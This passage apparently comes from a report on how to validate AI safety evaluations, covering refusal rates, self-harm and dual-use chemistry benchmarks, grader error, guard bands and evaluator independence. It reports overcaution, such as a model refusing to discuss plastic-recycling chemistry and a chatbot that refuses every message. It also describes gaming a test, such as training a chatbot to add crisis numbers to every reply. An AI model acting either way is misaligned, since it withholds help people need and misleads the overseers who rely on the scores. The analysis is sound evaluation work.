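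| Construct | Do the scores reflect safe handling and not something else? | Rewording items, comparing related tests, checking the grader |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Trials with real users, other languages and the finished product |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | Checks on whether some groups of users lose help they need |

The brief's main example is GPQA, a set of 448 advanced multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Salaudeen and colleagues judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer questions of this kind. A claim about specialised scientific knowledge in general would also need evidence from other sciences and from open-ended questions. They find that a high score gives little support to a claim about general reasoning, which would need evidence from areas such as logic puzzles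 and philosophy. They call these judgements subjective, and the framework doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

A policy goal may contain several claims that need different checks. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic wrote in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that people should get comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers about politics. A laboratory can check the accuracy of a polling date against an official record. To check balance, it needs raters with different political views, who may disagree.

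Two reasonable claims about the same product can also support different decisions. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude on consumer accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. Claude reliably offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, even when they tried to change the subject. But Common Sense Media also found that Claude often misjudged whether to give information, listen or refer the user to someone else, and it recommends that teenagers not use Claude for mental health or emotional support. An excellent score for Claude on a benchmark of crisis messages would be consistent with this recommendation.

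Developers often leave out the argument that connects a result to a decision. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, particularly for biological and cyber threats. Salaudeen and colleagues propose requiring developers in critical areas such as healthcare to supply this argument before deployment. A regulator could then reject a claim for lack of evidence without proving that the product is dangerous.

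### When refusing is the wrong answer

Refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, is a popular measure of safety partly because software can easily recognise most refusals. A high refusal rate is good evidence of safe behaviour when people ask how to make a nerve agent, because declining is nearly always right, but it is poor evidence in conversations about self-harm.

Suppose 100 of 400 test messages ask for a method of self-harm and the other 300 ask for support. Chatbot A refuses all 400. Chatbot B withholds the method in 98 of the 100 conversations that ask for one. It gives good support in 270 of the 300 conversations that ask for support and refuses the other 30.

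| | Refusal rate | Appropriate replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 100% | 25% |
| Chatbot B | 32% | 92% |

The refusal rate ranks the wrong chatbot first. Even 25% overstates A's performance, because a person who asks for a method probably needs support too. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic making the same point: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure."

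Anthropic says its tests of single messages about suicide and self-harm have three groups of items. Some messages show a clear risk, such as a user in crisis asking for methods. Others are benign, such as a question about suicide prevention research. The rest are ambiguous, such as a request for fiction or an indirect expression of distress. For the ambiguous messages, neither a refusal nor an answer is automatically right, so Anthropic has to write down what a good reply contains.

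Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme, recommends defining what counts as a pass or a fail and measuring both harmful compliance and over-refusal. It also recommends splitting a complex judgement into separate pass-or-fail questions. For a message that hints at self-harm, a grader could check separately whether the reply recognised the hint, withheld dangerous details and offered a route to human help. A developer would then know what to fix, but would still have to decide whether failing one question means the reply fails overall.

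### Whole conversations and enough of them

A test of single messages can miss harm that develops gradually. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's November recommendations in which a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but the conversation as a whole suggests a romance scam. Anthropic uses a second model to play the user, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

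This rule changes the measurand from the failure rate per reply to the failure rate per conversation. If a model fails on 2% of replies, and failures are independent, it will fail in 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of ten-reply conversations. A regulator who set a limit of 5% for single replies could not apply it unchanged to conversations. Developers would also need to test conversations of the same length, because shorter ones give a model fewer chances to fail.

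As a rough guide, the wellbeing guidance suggests at least 100 items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single messages. At a score of 90%, the 95% interval is about ±6 percentage points with 100 items and ±2 with 1,000. A chatbot that passes all 100 conversations could still fail in about 3% of similar ones, so 100 conversations are too few to show that rare failures stay within a limit of 1%.

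The guidance also recommends testing a model in the form people use. A test through a developer's programming interface is not a good test of a consumer chatbot, which may have extra instructions and safeguards. Yet Anthropic ran its self-harm tests without Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives the chatbot, to see the model's underlying tendencies. That is a legitimate purpose, but the scores then support claims about the model and not directly about the product.

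Ryan reports that Anthropic asks developers to prioritise defining what they want to measure before testing, validating automated graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. The studies of graders and repeated tests described earlier support all three steps. The company bases its recommendations on its own experience, and nobody has yet tested whether evaluations that follow them predict harm better than other evaluations do.

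### Chemistry questions with two uses

Some chemistry answers can help both a student and a poisoner. The research behind *Forbidden Science* (2025), a benchmark of dual-use questions, began partly because an Anthropic model refused to discuss chemical methods of recycling plastic, on the grounds that the chemicals might also cause harm. A benchmark that measures refusals could count this one as a success.

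DualChem, released in October 2026, contains 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and purification that could serve either legitimate research or misuse. Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI, developed it with the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Chemistry experts wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. Government specialists helped define the scope.

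*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the more than 30 models Scale tested answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a language model and 48% with one. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's researchers describe this help as uplift for a novice, but a chemistry graduate is not a complete novice. As the biology trial showed, better answers to written questions also don't necessarily lead to success in a laboratory.

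Models often recognised that a question had dual uses and answered it anyway. Sehwag had expected them to answer more often when the benefit was high and the risk low than in the opposite case, but FedScoop reports that she found no such pattern. The lack of a pattern is stronger evidence of a problem than the number of answers alone, because answering a dual-use question is often the right decision.

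The researchers also gave models examples that experts had labelled benign or harmful, and asked them to rate the severity of other scenarios. The models' ratings agreed only weakly with the experts' and varied a lot from case to case. Sehwag concludes that models can notice a sensitive subject without understanding what makes a question dual-use.

That conclusion depends on how well the experts agreed with one another, which the announcement does not report. Noisy expert ratings would lower a model's agreement with the experts even if the model rated the severity of every question correctly. The experts might also give more weight to how easily someone could carry out an attack, while a model gives more weight to how many people it could harm. Both are reasonable meanings of "severity", so the benchmark's developers would need to tell the experts and the models which one to use.

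### Grades relative to other models

A pass mark can be absolute, such as "no more than 1% unsafe replies", or relative to other models. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, mostly uses relative grades. It tests responses to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. Version 1.0 has five grades.

| Grade | Share of responses that break the benchmark's rules |
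|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

The reference rate comes from relatively small models with public weights that did well on the test. A relative grade lets a buyer see whether a product is better or worse than a readily available alternative. It also does not imply that a particular failure rate is safe.

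However, the grade alone does not show how often a chatbot fails. If the reference rate is 4%, a chatbot with a rate of 1.8% is "very good". If better reference models lower the reference rate to 1%, the same chatbot is only "fair". In both cases it would break the rules about 18,000 times in a million similar requests. The grades also don't account for over-refusal, so a chatbot that refused every request could be "excellent".

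A group of language models grades the responses, and MLCommons compared their labels with human ones. Even a grader with the same error rates on every chatbot can distort a relative grade. Suppose the true rates are 1% for a chatbot and 4% for the reference, so the chatbot should be graded "very good". A grader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity would measure about 3.8% and 6.1%. False alarms bring the two rates closer together, so the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.62 and the grade falls to "good". MLCommons should calculate the ratio from corrected rates, or at least publish the grader's error rates so that readers can make the correction.

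### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose the health ministry decides that an unsafe rate above 5% is unacceptable. It should not automatically pass every chatbot that scores below 5%, because the score is uncertain. The right cut-off also depends on how much worse it is to pass an unacceptable chatbot than to fail an acceptable one.

Call these two costs *C*ₚ and *C*f, and let *r* be the chance, given the test result, that the chatbot's true rate is above the limit. Passing it has an expected cost of *rC*ₚ, and failing it has an expected cost of (1 − *r*)*C*f. The ministry should therefore pass the chatbot only if

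*r* < *C*f / (*C*ₚ + *C*f).

If a wrong pass is nine times as bad as a wrong fail, *r* must be below 1/10. If the errors also follow a normal distribution and the ministry knew nothing about the chatbot before the test, the measured rate must be at least 1.28 standard uncertainties below the limit. The table gives the cut-off for two levels of uncertainty.

| Cost of a wrong pass compared with a wrong fail | Highest acceptable *r* | Cut-off, uncertainty of 2 points | Cut-off, uncertainty of 1 point |
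|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 9 times | 10% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| 19 times | 5% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 99 times | 1% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

Metrologists call the gap between the limit and the cut-off a guard band. A wide guard band fails more good products. With costs of nine to one, a chatbot whose true rate is an acceptable 3% would fail about 61% of the time if the test's uncertainty is 2 points, but about 24% if it is 1 point. Developers of safe chatbots therefore have a reason to pay for better tests. The ministry has no basis for setting the cut-off if a test's uncertainty is not stated.

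The calculation is a simplification. A chatbot with a 30% unsafe rate is much worse than one with 6%, but the formula treats them as equally bad. If the ministry knew that most chatbots submitted to it were good, it could use a more lenient cut-off. The ministry should also use the uncertainty from a full uncertainty budget like the one described earlier, or the cut-off will be too lenient.

### Whose needs count

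Failing a chatbot on a safety test can also hurt people, such as those who have nobody else to talk to at night. A test that measures harmful answers and needless refusals must weigh one against the other. Suppose in 1,000 conversations chatbot A gives one harmful answer and 60 needless refusals, while chatbot B gives five harmful answers and ten needless refusals. If a harmful answer counts ten times as much as a refusal, the totals are 70 for A and 60 for B, so B is better. If it counts 20 times as much, the totals are 80 and 110, so A is better. The two chatbots tie at a weight of 12.5.

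A chemist or programmer can't derive that weight from the data. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends involving psychologists, biologists or political scientists, depending on the risk, to identify realistic situations and define good replies. The wellbeing guidance calls for clinical and subject-matter experts. It doesn't mention people who have turned to a chatbot in a crisis, though they know things a clinician may not, such as how they hinted at what was wrong and which replies made them stop talking.

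Such people could write some of the opening messages in their own words and languages. According to the guidance, slang, coded terms, crisis services and cultural norms vary between regions. They could also rate whether a reply would have kept them talking. Clinicians would check whether its advice is correct, because in the study of technology-facilitated abuse, participants' confidence in advice was not a reliable sign of its quality. A panel of users, families and clinicians could then compare pairs of outcomes, such as one harmful answer and 20 needless refusals, and the laboratory could infer the weights from their choices.

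People in the most severe distress are the least likely to join a panel. Reading such messages can also be upsetting, so a laboratory should offer participants support and let them stop at any time. Panel members will disagree, as raters do. The laboratory can publish results for several weights instead of hiding the disagreement in an average, and the ministry can then choose a weight openly.

### Training towards a test

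Once a benchmark influences sales or approval, developers have an incentive to train their models to do well on it. Sometimes this is what a regulator wants. If a developer finds that its chatbot misses hints of self-harm and trains it on a wide range of them, both the score and the behaviour should improve. But if the grader rewards crisis numbers, the developer could also raise the score by teaching the chatbot to put one in every reply, even if users got no more help.

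A laboratory can tell these cases apart by writing new items that the developer has never seen. Suppose a model's failure rate falls from 10% to 2% on public items after training, but only from 10% to 8% on new items, so that a quarter of the improvement has carried over. With 500 independent new items for each version, the 2-point fall has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 3.5 points, so there might be no real improvement on new items. Using the same new items for both versions would usually give a more precise comparison. To show that the training caused the change, the developer should keep everything else about the two versions the same.

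Scale kept DualChem's questions private for this reason. Its policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. Auditors found faults in many items of SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath even though experts had checked them. It would be better to publish a sample of the private items, let a few independent reviewers inspect them all, and release the rest when the test is replaced.

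### Who should check the tests

Developers write many of the tests they use to judge their own models. They know their systems well and can test them throughout training, but they also benefit from a good result. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance lists having a model grade itself or a related model as a common fault, but Anthropic did this when it used Opus 4.7 to score Opus 4.8.

OpenAI reports that in 2025 it and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. This exposed each company's models to tests its own staff had not designed. It did not show that either company's tests were valid, because a rival can correctly run a badly designed test.

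Outside evaluators often work under conditions that the developer sets. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent evaluations, says they often need at least 20.

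Money and personal ties can also affect independence. Anthropic has given evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture employee-like access, while another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to sell AI tools to businesses. METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, discloses that its access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Neither fact shows that an evaluation is wrong. But experts without these ties are scarce, so disclosure alone won't solve the problem.

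In September 2026, six AI companies pledged at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, and NPR reports that no law requires outside evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that only a legal requirement would give evaluators enough bargaining power.

Requiring developers to hire an evaluator would not settle who checks the evaluator's tests. Whoever reviews the tests needs the items, the full responses, the grader's labels and permission to have people relabel a random sample. A public body could pay for the review from a levy on developers and choose the reviewer itself, so that a reviewer who finds a fault doesn't risk losing the next contract. The public body would need its own technical staff, and it might face political pressure instead of commercial pressure.

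### Common standards now or later

Common standards would stop developers from choosing whichever benchmark makes their model look best, which is easy when bias tests rank models differently. They would also let buyers compare products and let a second laboratory repeat a test. Evaluators told NPR that there are currently no agreed rules on what a report must include. Anthropic also acknowledges that the industry is still working towards clear standards for how models should behave when, for example, someone turns to them in a mental health crisis.

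The argument for waiting is that the tests are still weak and quickly go out of date. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many benchmark tasks in dual-use biology are no longer informative, although some hard ones still distinguish between models. A law naming the older tasks would have required developers to keep running tests that reveal little. Companies would also train towards the named tests, and companies that had already passed would have a reason to oppose better ones.

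These arguments conflict less if a standard fixes the evidence that developers must provide but leaves the choice of test items open. It could require a stated claim, a check of the grader against human judgement, an uncertainty estimate that accounts for more than the number of items, and access for an independent reviewer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, adds that results should be reported with their limitations, since safe tests can't fully reproduce advanced laboratories or real crises. AEF-1 already partly takes this approach, because it covers the conditions of an evaluation and not its questions.

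Requirements of this kind make two products comparable only if both developers run the same test. A regulator could name a common set of items for a limited period, perhaps a year, and have a replacement ready before that period ends. Running both sets on the same models would show how much of a change in scores comes from the new test.
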